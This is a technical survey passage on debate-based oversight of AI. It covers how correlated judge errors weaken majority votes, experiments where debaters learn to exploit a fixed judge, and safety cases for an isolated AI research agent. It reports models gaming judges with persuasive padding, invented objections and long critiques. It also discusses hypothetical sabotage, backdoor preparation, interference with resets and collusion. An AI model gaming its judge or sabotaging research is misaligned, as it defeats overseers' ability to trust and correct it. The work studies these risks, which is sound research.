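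Soundness doesn't depend on stability when there is no vote. Adding the vote makes safety depend on the evidence really being independent, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain. If it isn't, the procedure with votes may give a different answer from the procedure with O\*, and debate will then reward the answer from the votes.

### Fifteen judgements with a shared cause

The table gives the chance that a majority vote is wrong when each judgement is 80% accurate, under different assumptions about where the errors come from. In the middle rows, a shared cause makes every judgement wrong on some questions, and independent errors on the remaining questions bring each judgement's overall error rate to 20%.

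| Source of the errors | 15 judgements | 101 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.4% | less than one in a billion |
| Shared cause on 1% of questions | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Shared cause on 10% of questions | 10% | 10% |
| All from one shared cause | 20% | 20% |

If a shared cause makes all the voters wrong on one question in a hundred, the error rate of a 15-person vote triples, and collecting more judgements can't bring it below 1%. In the pull request dispute, the official documentation, a tutorial based on it and a forum answer that quotes it count as three pieces of evidence, but they can all be wrong for the same reason. An error in a production test is more likely to have a different cause.

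Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can verify s-support by querying the oracles. An example shows why querying the human oracle alone isn't enough. Suppose fifteen reviewers each report what an outdated manual says, and each independently misreads it 20% of the time. Their answers scatter around the manual's claim just as independent reviewers' answers would scatter around the truth, so no statistical test on the answers can distinguish the two cases. Somebody has to know where the reviewers got their information, and the paper leaves open how a judge could establish this in general.

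*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post, derives what happens when errors in the judgements are not independent. According to the post, nobody who works on debate protocols has checked it. Let p be the error rate of each judgement. If a shared blind spot occurs with probability p and makes every judgement wrong, the majority is also wrong with probability p, however many judgements there are. This result is correct and appears in the last row of the table.

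The post also considers weaker correlations. If any two errors have correlation r, the share of wrong judgements among k has variance p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. It therefore varies as much as the share among k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judgements, a number that never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.01, even ten billion judgements are equivalent to at most 100 independent ones. The algebra is right, but the comparison applies only to the variance and can make a vote look much safer than it is. For a very large number of judgements, a standard inequality due to Cantelli gives

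P(majority wrong) ≤ v / (v + (1/2 − p)²), where v = r·p(1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.01, this is 1.7%. A vote of 101 independent judgements would be wrong less than one time in a billion.

The post wrongly claims that the blind spot is the worst case and reaches this limit. When all the errors occur together, r = 1 and the limit simplifies to 4p(1 − p). For p = 0.2 that is 64%, but the blind spot makes the vote wrong only 20% of the time. An adversary can do more harm by making only a bare majority of the judgements wrong on the questions it targets. Suppose 8 of the 15 judgements are wrong on 37.5% of questions, a different eight each time, and all 15 are right on the rest. Each judgement is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong 37.5% of the time. The post's warning still holds, since the true worst case is nearly twice as bad as its example.

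As a partial defence, the post suggests estimating r from past debates with the same prover and refusing to trust a vote when the limit is too high. The estimate requires past questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody can identify the errors. The post also concedes that a patient adversary could build a clean record first.

### Checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) assumes a truth that doesn't depend on the human. A single language model defends a fixed claim, and a person checks details of it. The theorem accounts for errors in the person's checks.

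A check counts as evidence only if it has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. Questions that only clarify the model's argument don't count. Suppose the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement before the conversation starts, then picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If there are 100 requirements and at least one fails, each draw has at least a 1% chance of finding a failure.

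Let f be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let h be the smallest chance that the person does so. A false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − h(1 − f).

A running score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by the inverse of this number. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it when the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 20, a false claim has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, even if the model adapts its answers. This bound holds for each false claim, not just on average over questions.

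The method works well when a simple check is likely to expose a false claim. To test whether C = AB for matrices A, B and C, the person can multiply both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. With f = 0.5 and h = 0.98, a false claim passes one check with probability at most 51% and five checks with probability at most 3.5%. A true claim passes all five with probability at least 90%, if the model always supplies what the check requires.

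The schedule is much harder to certify. With h = 0.9, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organiser needs 332 passed checks to reach the same threshold. A true claim would almost never pass that many, since the organiser has a 10% chance of making a mistake on each one. The number rises to 1,663 if the organiser follows up suspicions in four-fifths of the rounds and draws at random in the rest, because the theorem's bound doesn't count the checks based on suspicion. Checking all 100 requirements once would be more sensible, though its error rate would need a separate analysis.

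The theorem allows the rounds to be dependent, but f and h must hold after every possible history, including one in which the person has already made mistakes without noticing. This excludes many cases in which a single cause leads to errors in several rounds. Suppose a reviewer has a 2% chance of misunderstanding the matrix test and would then pass every check, but otherwise makes no mistakes. The reviewer is right in 98% of reviews in any given round, so h looks like 0.98. With ten checks, the formula would limit false acceptance to 0.12%, while the true figure could be 2.1%. The formula doesn't apply here because h doesn't hold after every history: after one misunderstood check, the chance of carrying out the next one correctly is zero.

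The bound on f can come from the structure of the task, but Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured h for human reviewers. Their simulations used models for both roles and let the verifier choose its own questions instead of following prescribed checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. Haiku accepted 32.1% of the wrong initial answers without revision, compared with 25.0% of the right ones, so surviving the questioning was no sign that an answer was right. The framework also excludes contested judgements, and checking that a source contains a claim doesn't establish that the claim is correct.

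The table compares these methods, treating Cliff separately because he needs an extra assumption.

| Repair | Assumption | Cost | What is certified if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rule, Irving | The judge errs on at most a share β of μ, and the debaters have unlimited computing power | True claims lose if they lack a robust argument | With unlimited debaters, the claim withstands any changes to a share β of the judge's answers, but may be false |
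| Rejection by a saved copy, Irving | The copy can also identify the judge's relevant errors before the debate | Developers must query the copy and check how often it rejects | The claim withstands the objections this copy found |
| Majority vote, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Each question has enough supporting evidence with independent errors | κ^d pieces of evidence per question, and wider splits | At best, the answer matches what M gives when this judge's votes replace O\* |
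| Prescribed checks, Zhang and colleagues | The limits f and h hold after every history | Many checks when each is weak, and more rejections of true claims | The claim passed these checks as this person carried them out |

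## Measuring how often the judge errs after a debate

Each of these repairs depends on a fact about the judge that no proof establishes, such as the share β of small questions the judge gets wrong. To estimate β, an experimenter has to check the judge's verdicts on questions with known answers. These should be the questions debaters steer towards, not an ordinary sample. The debaters also have to be trained or selected to be good at winning, because a debater who isn't trying hard may never find the judge's weak points.

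Few experiments come close to measuring how often the judge errs at a leaf. Most ask the judge for a verdict on a whole answer, so they measure how often debates end wrongly. The largest error, δ, is even harder to estimate, because it can be far above the average. But a single debate can show that δ is large. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and only two of the judge's eight votes accept it after Bob's critique. Its score is then 0.25, and the best possible critique can't leave it with a higher one, so by definition δ is at least 0.75. A wrong answer that wins six of the eight votes doesn't show that δ is large, because Bob may have missed a critique that would have lowered its score.

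### Why a rising win rate proves little

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) gives the usual definitions of win rate and judge accuracy for debates in which each side defends an assigned answer. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, averaged over both assignments of sides. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known answer when two copies of the same debater argue, so that a difference in skill doesn't decide the result.

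When Alice chooses her own answer, a third quantity, how often that answer is right, matters more. Suppose 70% of her answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. She wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of her debates. After more training, 65% of her answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. She now wins 83% of her debates, although she is wrong more often.

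The judge has become less informative in this example. The Matthews correlation coefficient between the verdicts and the known answers falls from 0.69 to 0.44, where 1 means the judge is always right and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

### Training against a fixed judge

The most direct test of whether better debating leads to more truthful outcomes is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both Alice and Bob on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. Alice's reward was the share of eight judge votes that she won, and Bob received the rest. The experimenters used the known answers only for measurement.

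When Alice trained without a critic, her reward kept rising while her accuracy and the correlation between the judge's judgments and the truth both fell. She had learned to add material that swayed the judge without improving the mathematics. One such addition appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

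With Bob as critic, the judge's correlation held up for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the known answers. The paper estimates a 99.9% probability that accuracy peaked higher with debate than without a critic, but notes that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The difference after the peak is the more useful result, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

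The experimenters had adjusted the game that produced this result. In early runs, Bob's critiques grew longer, exploiting a bias in the judge, until he won almost every debate. Limiting him to between 50 and 150 words solved the problem but made subtle errors harder to explain. The researchers think that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default, unless the rules restrict the players. A developer who knew none of the answers could still notice that a critic was winning nearly every debate, but would need questions with known answers to confirm that the limit had worked.

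The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's correlation with the truth declined faster, and Bob relied mostly on invented objections, which often worked. Letting Alice reply to him restored most of the lost accuracy, even though her replies also became more aggressive. With the normal judge, letting her reply had made no difference.

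In another test, Alice's solutions stayed fixed and Bob, trained on the known answers, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When his reward instead depended on persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may therefore still make some errors even when the critic knows the answer, though the researchers can't say whether the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy for Bob to learn from.

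A judge can also become less accurate while the answers improve. The paper discusses a concurrent experiment, on easier mathematics problems, in which the proposer's accuracy rose even though the critic had learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Suppose the judge comes to accept only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It then rejects 70% of right answers, but Alice's answer is still 20 percentage points more likely to be accepted if it is right. Her incentive depends on this difference, so the judge's error rate can't be used as a substitute for the output error rate e, and an experiment should report both.

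### Selecting arguments instead of training

A way to apply pressure that takes less compute is to generate many arguments and keep those the judge scores highest. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every solution-critique pair. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if Alice drew n solutions and submitted the one with the highest score. Each solution has a 2% chance of being submitted when n = 1, but the highest-scoring of the 50 has a 33% chance when n = 20.

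On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. When a critic was added, selection raised accuracy instead. On logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, selection against the same judge improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, so a weak judge isn't always misleading. On formal mathematical proofs, the critic helped, but adding a round in which Alice replied lowered accuracy and raised her win rate.

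Selecting the most damaging critique rather than a random one made almost no difference to accuracy. The theory of debate relies on Bob playing well, so a stronger critique should have helped. But the main experiment covered only 28 questions, and the estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit. The judge also had to give its verdict without reasoning first. Unlike training, which can teach the model new tricks, selection can find only those it already produces now and then.

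### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured verdicts without training any models. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker one judged whether it was right. In the baseline, called consultancy, only the proposer argued. In the debate condition, a critic decided whether it agreed with the answer and then argued for its view. The judge could see the whole problem in both conditions. The programming set had 976 problems and the logic set, ARC-AGI-2, had 120.

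The study reports macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two. A judge who approves everything does badly on this measure, even if most answers are right. The table gives the change from consultancy to debate. Its last column shows the share of sampled correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
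|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt but remained statistically significant. Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to approve wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

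A forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes the same study, with the same authors, model pairs and results. Its summary says that debate helped once the judge was above a capability threshold, while the paper says that raw judge capability doesn't predict which pairs benefit. The table favours the paper, because the two judges that solved the fewest problems both gained from debate. However, their puzzles were also much harder, so their solving rates aren't comparable with those on code. Among the three code judges, only the best solver gained. This is consistent with a threshold at a solving rate between 59% and 65% on the code task, but equally consistent with some other difference between the models. Neither document establishes a capability level below which debate fails.

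According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims for itself. Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate didn't help, so the study can't show which one mattered.

One transcript in the post shows the second failure. The critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge replied, with high confidence, that the code handled zero as a special case, but the code contained no such case. β counts this kind of error, in which the dispute has narrowed to a small question and the judge gets it wrong despite having the answer in front of it.

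People may also benefit from checking concrete points. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, judges who said they had relied on physical evidence tended to be right more often, though the samples were small.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* did not reward its critic for winning and let it agree with the proposer. A commenter objected that the critic was closer to a grader than to an opponent, and the authors accepted that their form of debate was not adversarial. Their results show what a sincere critic can do for a weak judge, but not how the judge would perform against a critic trained to win.

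### A theorem about weak judges

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that experts should cooperate when the judge is weak. Two models begin with different answers, one of which is right. In the paper's version of debate, each model must defend its own answer to the end. In disagreement resolution, the models look for the crux of the dispute, and either may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then decides.

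Under their Theorem 3, disagreement resolution is at least as accurate as debate when the judge is weak enough. The theorem assumes that the experts are reasonably calibrated, meaning they are confident in an answer about as often as they should be. The judge must be less capable than the better expert, and must nearly always accept an answer on which the experts agree. If the experts still disagree, the judge nearly always picks one of their two answers, and the chance of picking the right one falls to a half as the judge's ability falls to zero.

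A little algebra, which the paper doesn't give in this form, shows what decides the comparison. Let T be the chance that the experts agree on the right answer, F the chance that they agree on the wrong one, and g the chance that the judge picks correctly between two answers. If g is the same under both methods, debate has an accuracy of about g, and disagreement resolution has T + (1 − T − F)g. The second is larger exactly when

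T / (T + F) > g.

Cooperation does better than debate if the experts' agreements are right more often than the judge's choices. If the judge can only guess, this holds as long as most of the agreements are right.

The assumption about g already contains much of the conclusion. Supporters of debate hope that the argument will narrow to a question even a weak judge can answer, so g could be high for a judge who couldn't solve the original problem. The theorem rules this out for the weakest judges. It also assumes cooperative experts. Jiang and colleagues accept that both methods are vulnerable to a dishonest model, so their theorem doesn't show which one would hold up better under training for reward.

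The researchers tested disagreement resolution and debate on 620 difficult questions on which exactly one expert was right. With GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B as judges, accuracy averaged 62.1% for disagreement resolution and 49.2% for debate. Choosing at random between the experts' two answers would score 50%, so debate gave these judges no measurable help in telling the experts apart. The judges alone scored 19.6%, but they had to choose among all the options. They scored 57.0% when shown two separate arguments without any interaction. Always trusting the stronger expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%, higher than the average for any of the methods. In a comparison of judges of different ability, debate came out about three points ahead with the stronger ones.

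The 62.1% mostly measures how the experts performed. When they agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it provided almost no protection against errors they shared. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 persuaded each other of the wrong answer most of the time, and accuracy was about 38%.

### Human judges and hidden texts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar technologies, and each human judge chose between two statements before and after reading one debate. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which would match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. If there were 92 judges, the increase is statistically significant, but the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it might be no better than guessing.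 Among people who instead questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Accuracy also rose from 50.6% to 58.4% when the second question was about a related subject. The paper reports this as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of transfer. Among AI judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The debaters followed prompts and had not been trained to win.

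In earlier experiments, debate helped most clearly when debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated questions about long stories. Human judges who saw only the debate and selected quotations were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for an answer that was as likely to be wrong as right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Accuracy rose from 48% without a debate to 76% with one for AI judges, and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Selecting more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

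With a single consultant, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, warned that the AI judge in that comparison was much too easy to exploit, since it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. He and two colleagues therefore trained both the debaters and a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The judge again became more accurate as the debaters improved, and debate was the only method that produced a significant gain of this kind.

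Tests in which only the debaters can read the source text may overstate how well debate works elsewhere. A debater who quotes the right passage gives the judge evidence the judge couldn't otherwise get, so part of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from better checking. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see everything. Debate's advantage over a single consultant was smaller on these tasks, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

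### What 90% accuracy establishes

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict in 900 of 1,000 debates on a benchmark. If the questions are a random sample, the judge's error rate on questions of that kind, argued by those debaters, is probably between 8% and 12%. That range holds only if the benchmark's answers are right. A version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* that also covers mathematics reports that machine-generated labels were often wrong and that three datasets were abandoned as a result. If 4% of the labels in the example are wrong, the judge's true error rate on the 1,000 debates could be from 6% to 14%.

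Overall accuracy can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 proposed answers are right. A judge who accepts all 800 and half of the 200 wrong answers is 90% accurate, but a system trained on the verdicts would be rewarded for learning which wrong answers the judge accepts. Developers therefore need separate error rates for right and wrong answers.

The 10% figure is also not an estimate of β or δ. Verdict errors can be far more common than leaf errors when debaters choose the leaf, and a single right answer that every vote rejects makes δ equal to 1. The 90% figure remains useful if the developer stops training and uses the system only on questions of the same kind, because then neither the debaters nor the questions change.

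### Stronger debaters and unknown answers

To account for stronger debaters, a developer needs to measure how the judge's accuracy changes as debaters improve. This requires grading the judge's verdicts for correctness throughout training, then training new opponents against the same judge for longer than the system itself trained. Some of these opponents should start out trying to mislead the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an Alice instructed to give wrong answers soon ignored the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. But a Bob instructed to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing him. The researchers call this a mild test, because a misleading prompt is easier to unlearn than a habit acquired in training.

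They also found that learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes on many different questions. If so, a trick that Alice learns on questions without known answers should also show up on questions with known answers. Even when most answers are unknown, a developer could watch for exploitation by mixing a few questions with known answers into training and checking whether the judge's accuracy on them falls. This would fail if Alice could tell which questions were checkable, or if the trick worked only on subjective questions.

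Experimenters can also check the judge's verdicts against specialists' answers, much as Irving suggested, though this won't reveal errors that the judge and the specialists share. Checking only final answers isn't enough. In pilot debates on olympiad mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. Checking only the answer would count a judge as wrong for rejecting such a solution because of its reasoning, and as right for missing the flaw. Elasky and colleagues plan to use rubrics that mark each step separately. This would also bring the measurement closer to β, because each rubric item is a small question with its own answer.

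## Stating what the guarantee supports in a safety case

Somebody deciding whether to deploy a system needs an argument that connects the theorem and the measurements to what the system could do in use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call such an argument a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. The developer usually prepares it before a major decision, and an independent third party reviews it.

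The debate-based sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a safety case of this kind with many parts missing. They wrote it to find out which parts researchers still have to supply, and they say nobody could make a strong argument from it with current techniques. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers send questions to a datacentre with no outside connection, where the agent spends about 12 hours on work that would take a person one to two weeks. The agent sends back a document like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The sketch focuses mainly on sabotage, such as faked data or bugs hidden in the code.

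The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium.
2. In any approximate equilibrium, the system is wrong on at most a small share of questions.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit during deployment, because training continues.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with that many errors.

The evidence for the first claim is thin. Buhl and colleagues would want a proof that suitable debaters exist, a training curve that has levelled off, and an exploration guarantee, which nobody yet knows how to provide. They also need a reason to think that ordinary training can find the equilibrium. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) notes that efficient convergence has been proved for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, but that the losses of today's models are generally not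 convex.

### Where "correct by the judge" becomes "true"

The second claim has two parts. One is that at equilibrium the system's answers match those of M, the full checking procedure that is impractical to run, or those of a slightly perturbed version of M. Theorems about debate support this part. The other is that, for most tasks, every slightly perturbed version of M gives true answers. No theorem about debate supports this step from the judge's standard to the truth.

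M can fail even with a faultless judge. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an argument that defines a term differently in different subclaims. Suppose one subclaim is that a training method is robust, where "robust" means that it works with different random seeds, and another is that robust methods are safe to deploy, where "robust" means able to withstand attack. A judge who sees one subclaim at a time could correctly accept both, but together they wouldn't justify concluding that the method is safe to deploy. Some debate protocols use cross-examination to penalize this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate, which the sketch uses, doesn't. M may also fail to support true answers that researchers know only from long experience and can't defend step by step.

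The safety case requires two separate assumptions about the judge's accuracy, because a model imitating a person does most of the judging. One bounds the human's systematic error relative to reality, and the other bounds the model's systematic error relative to the human. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. On yes-or-no questions, the two systematic errors can add up. If people are wrong on 2% of small questions and the model departs from their answers on another 3%, the model may be wrong on 5%.

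Developers can measure how far the model departs from human judgement by asking people the same questions. But a capable model might misrepresent human judgement deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. The sketch proposes to rule this out with tests showing that the model lacks the necessary capabilities, but leaves open whether this argument would work for a model capable enough to judge. It also proposes trial debates to assess the human's own errors. In fields such as mathematics, developers could compare the human's judgements with known answers. In other fields, they could check whether the judgements look reasonable and avoid known biases, but this would miss any bias nobody has thought of.

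Buhl and colleagues also say that it is hard to know what level of systematic error is low enough. For the sensitivity debate of Li and colleagues, a limit follows from their soundness proof, although they don't derive it. Suppose the rules for combining subclaims are right, but M's answer with this judge is false. Fill in the argument tree with the answers that are right by the judge's standard, and let Bob sample from it by the usual rule. The proof then shows that he reaches a leaf the judge gets wrong with probability at least ρ^(−d), where ρ is the sensitivity limit and d the depth. It follows that

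share of M's answers that are false ≤ ρ^d × the judge's error rate on the leaves Bob samples.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, keeping M's false answers to 5% requires a judge who errs on at most one in 1,280 of these leaves. To establish that with 95% confidence, a developer would have to check the judge's answers on about 3,800 independently sampled leaves against the truth and find no errors. If the judge errs on 5% of the leaves, the limit on M's false answers is 320%, which rules nothing out because it exceeds 100%.

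### Errors that continued training leaves in place

The third and fourth claims depend on the deployment being low-stakes, an idea Buhl and colleagues take from Christiano. A deployment is low-stakes if a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ℓ be the most damage a single decision can do, and k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. The product ℓk, roughly the damage the system could do before anyone corrects it, must be small compared with everything at stake.

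Regret is the total value lost in comparison with an aligned system. Buhl and colleagues suggest, in a footnote, that a safety case could claim a regret bound of

O(ℓk√T + ℓeT),

where T is the number of decisions and e is the output error rate at equilibrium. (The paper writes ρ for ℓ and ε′ for e.) The notation O(...) means that the regret is at most some constant times the expression in brackets.

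The first term is the loss from adapting to new kinds of question. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its average per decision falls as deployment goes on. The second term is the loss from errors that remain even when the system plays as well as it did in training, and it grows with every decision. If the constant and ℓ are 1, k is 10 and e is 4%, then after 10,000 decisions the first term is 1,000 and the second is 400. After a million decisions, they are 10,000 and 40,000.

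For the bound to describe real losses, e has to be the share of answers that are false, including those the judge wrongly approves. Suppose 4% of answers differ from M's because of imperfect play, and M's own answers are false 5% of the time. The true error rate is then at most 9%, and the second term rises to as much as 90,000. Even with perfect play, it could be as high as 50,000. Retraining doesn't help with the errors that remain, because the same judge decides the debates used for retraining. If the judge accepts a certain kind of false result, each update rewards the system for producing it.

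Retraining can also come too late. If ten bad actions are enough to sabotage a project and k is 10 or more, a system that suddenly starts to misbehave can finish the sabotage before the first correction takes effect. The delay therefore has to be short compared with the number of actions needed to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues haven't settled what counts as one action for an agent working in a datacentre, so neither the delay nor that number is well defined yet.

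### One hundred actions, ten of them bad

The sketch's fourth claim compares how many bad actions sabotage would take with how many the agent is likely to take in one run. Buhl and colleagues call this comparison straightforward but give no figures. Suppose a run consists of 100 actions and sabotage takes at least ten bad ones. If 4% of actions are bad because of imperfect play, and each is bad independently of the others, the chance of ten or more is about 0.7%. Judge error that makes another 5% of actions bad raises the chance to about 41%. Roughly doubling the rate of bad actions increases the risk about sixtyfold because the expected number of bad actions rises to nine, just below the threshold of ten.

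The 0.7% risk applies to each run. If the agent completes one run a day for 100 days, the chance that at least one run contains ten bad actions is about 50%.

These figures depend on errors being independent, which the debate theorems don't establish. The table gives the chance of ten or more bad actions in a run under three assumptions with the same average error rates.

| How the bad actions fall | 4% of actions bad | 9% of actions bad |
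|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.7% | 41% |
| All 100 actions in a run are bad together, or none are | 4% | 9% |
| Exactly ten in some runs, none in the others | 40% | 90% |

A shared cause of errors can make the risk in one run higher or lower, so a developer who knows only the average error rate can't calculate that risk. A shared cause can also remove the benefit of a setting where sabotage takes more bad actions. If each action has a 9% chance of being bad and errors are independent, requiring 20 bad actions instead of 10 lowers the chance of sabotage from 41% to about 0.05%. If all the actions in a run go wrong together, the chance is 9% in both settings.

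The last row is the worst case. Ten bad actions in 40% of runs average four per run, so an average error rate of 4% can't rule this case out. A guarantee that held within each run would rule it out, because at most four of the 100 actions could then be bad. But the theorem for prover-estimator debate limits only the average over questions, so the errors could fall wherever they would do the most harm.

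### How the sketch limits the damage

Nobody can tell where the judge's errors lie or what they would lead to, so Buhl and colleagues allow for coordinated errors by treating every error as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. This is a sensible way to decide how many bad actions sabotage would take. But an adversary who chooses what each bad action does would also choose when to take it. A developer who makes this assumption therefore can't use the independent row of the table, and has to keep the error rate low enough for the last row.

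Restricting the agent to AI research questions without value judgements removes some moral and emotional bias, though Buhl and colleagues expect reasoning failures and cognitive biases to remain. They also assume that the agent isn't extremely superhuman.

As an extra check on the final paper, a version of the model trained for the purpose debates whether the paper contains false claims, and developers use the paper only if it passes all n debates. Suppose a paper with false claims has a 10% chance of passing one debate. If the debates' errors are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of passing three. If the 10% comes entirely from subjects where the judge has a blind spot, a paper that passes one debate will pass all three, and the chance remains 10%.

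Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop bad actions from accumulating across runs. The sketch acknowledges that an agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same model might coordinate without exchanging messages. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after a security incident in July 2026 involving its agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. If the agent can reach outside systems, a single action may do far more damage than the safety case assumed, and ℓ is no longer small.

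A model can commit sabotage without giving any wrong answers. Pfau, a co-author of the sketch, describes a model whose responses all look good and are individually reasonable, but which consistently steers researchers away from a promising direction or prepares a code base for a later backdoor. An error rate doesn't count such responses, so even e = 0 leaves this risk in place. His team has considered a game whose optimal outputs would look like random picks from all the good solutions, to make it harder for a model to pursue a hidden aim by choosing between them, but he presented this as an idea rather than a working method.

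### The hope that severe errors are rarer

The worst-case treatment may be far too pessimistic. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that human judges err less often when an error would do more harm, so that judges would catch the most harmful mistakes and miss only inconsequential ones. They offer this as a hope for high-stakes settings, where their main argument fails, and give no evidence for it.

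An experiment could test this by planting flaws in research papers, having specialists grade each flaw by the harm it would cause, and recording how often the judge misses flaws of each grade after a debate. Suppose a severe flaw causes 100 times as much harm as a minor one, and the two are equally common. If the judge misses 10% of the minor flaws, it must miss fewer than 0.1% of the severe ones for the missed severe flaws to cause less total harm. Showing this with 95% confidence would require the judge to catch every flaw in a sample of about 3,000 severe ones.

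The flaws would also have to come from a system trained to get severe ones past the judge, since flaws planted by researchers may be easier to spot. There is some reason to expect that judges will miss severe flaws. Such flaws can be hard to notice. For example, one wrong sign in the code for a safety test could make a dangerous model look safe. And if judges want new safety schemes to work, they may be easiest to mislead about those schemes, where mistakes matter most.

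### Wording for three claims

A developer can make a claim about agreement with the judge, about truth, or about outcomes, and each successive claim requires additional evidence. The examples below use the sensitivity debate of Li and colleagues, with ρ = 4 and depth 3, because its conversions are the simplest. The figures are illustrative.

A claim relative to the judge could read:

> On average, the system's answer differs from the answer M would give with this judge on at most 4% of questions like those in training. This assumes that each debater's play gap is at most 0.0003 and that the system can defend a suitable argument tree on every question.

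To support this claim, the developer needs a proof that covers the protocol as actually run, an upper bound on the play gap, and evidence that suitable arguments exist for this kind of question. The judge's accuracy is irrelevant to the claim. The claim should identify the judge, including the version of any model imitating a person, because M may give different answers with a different judge.

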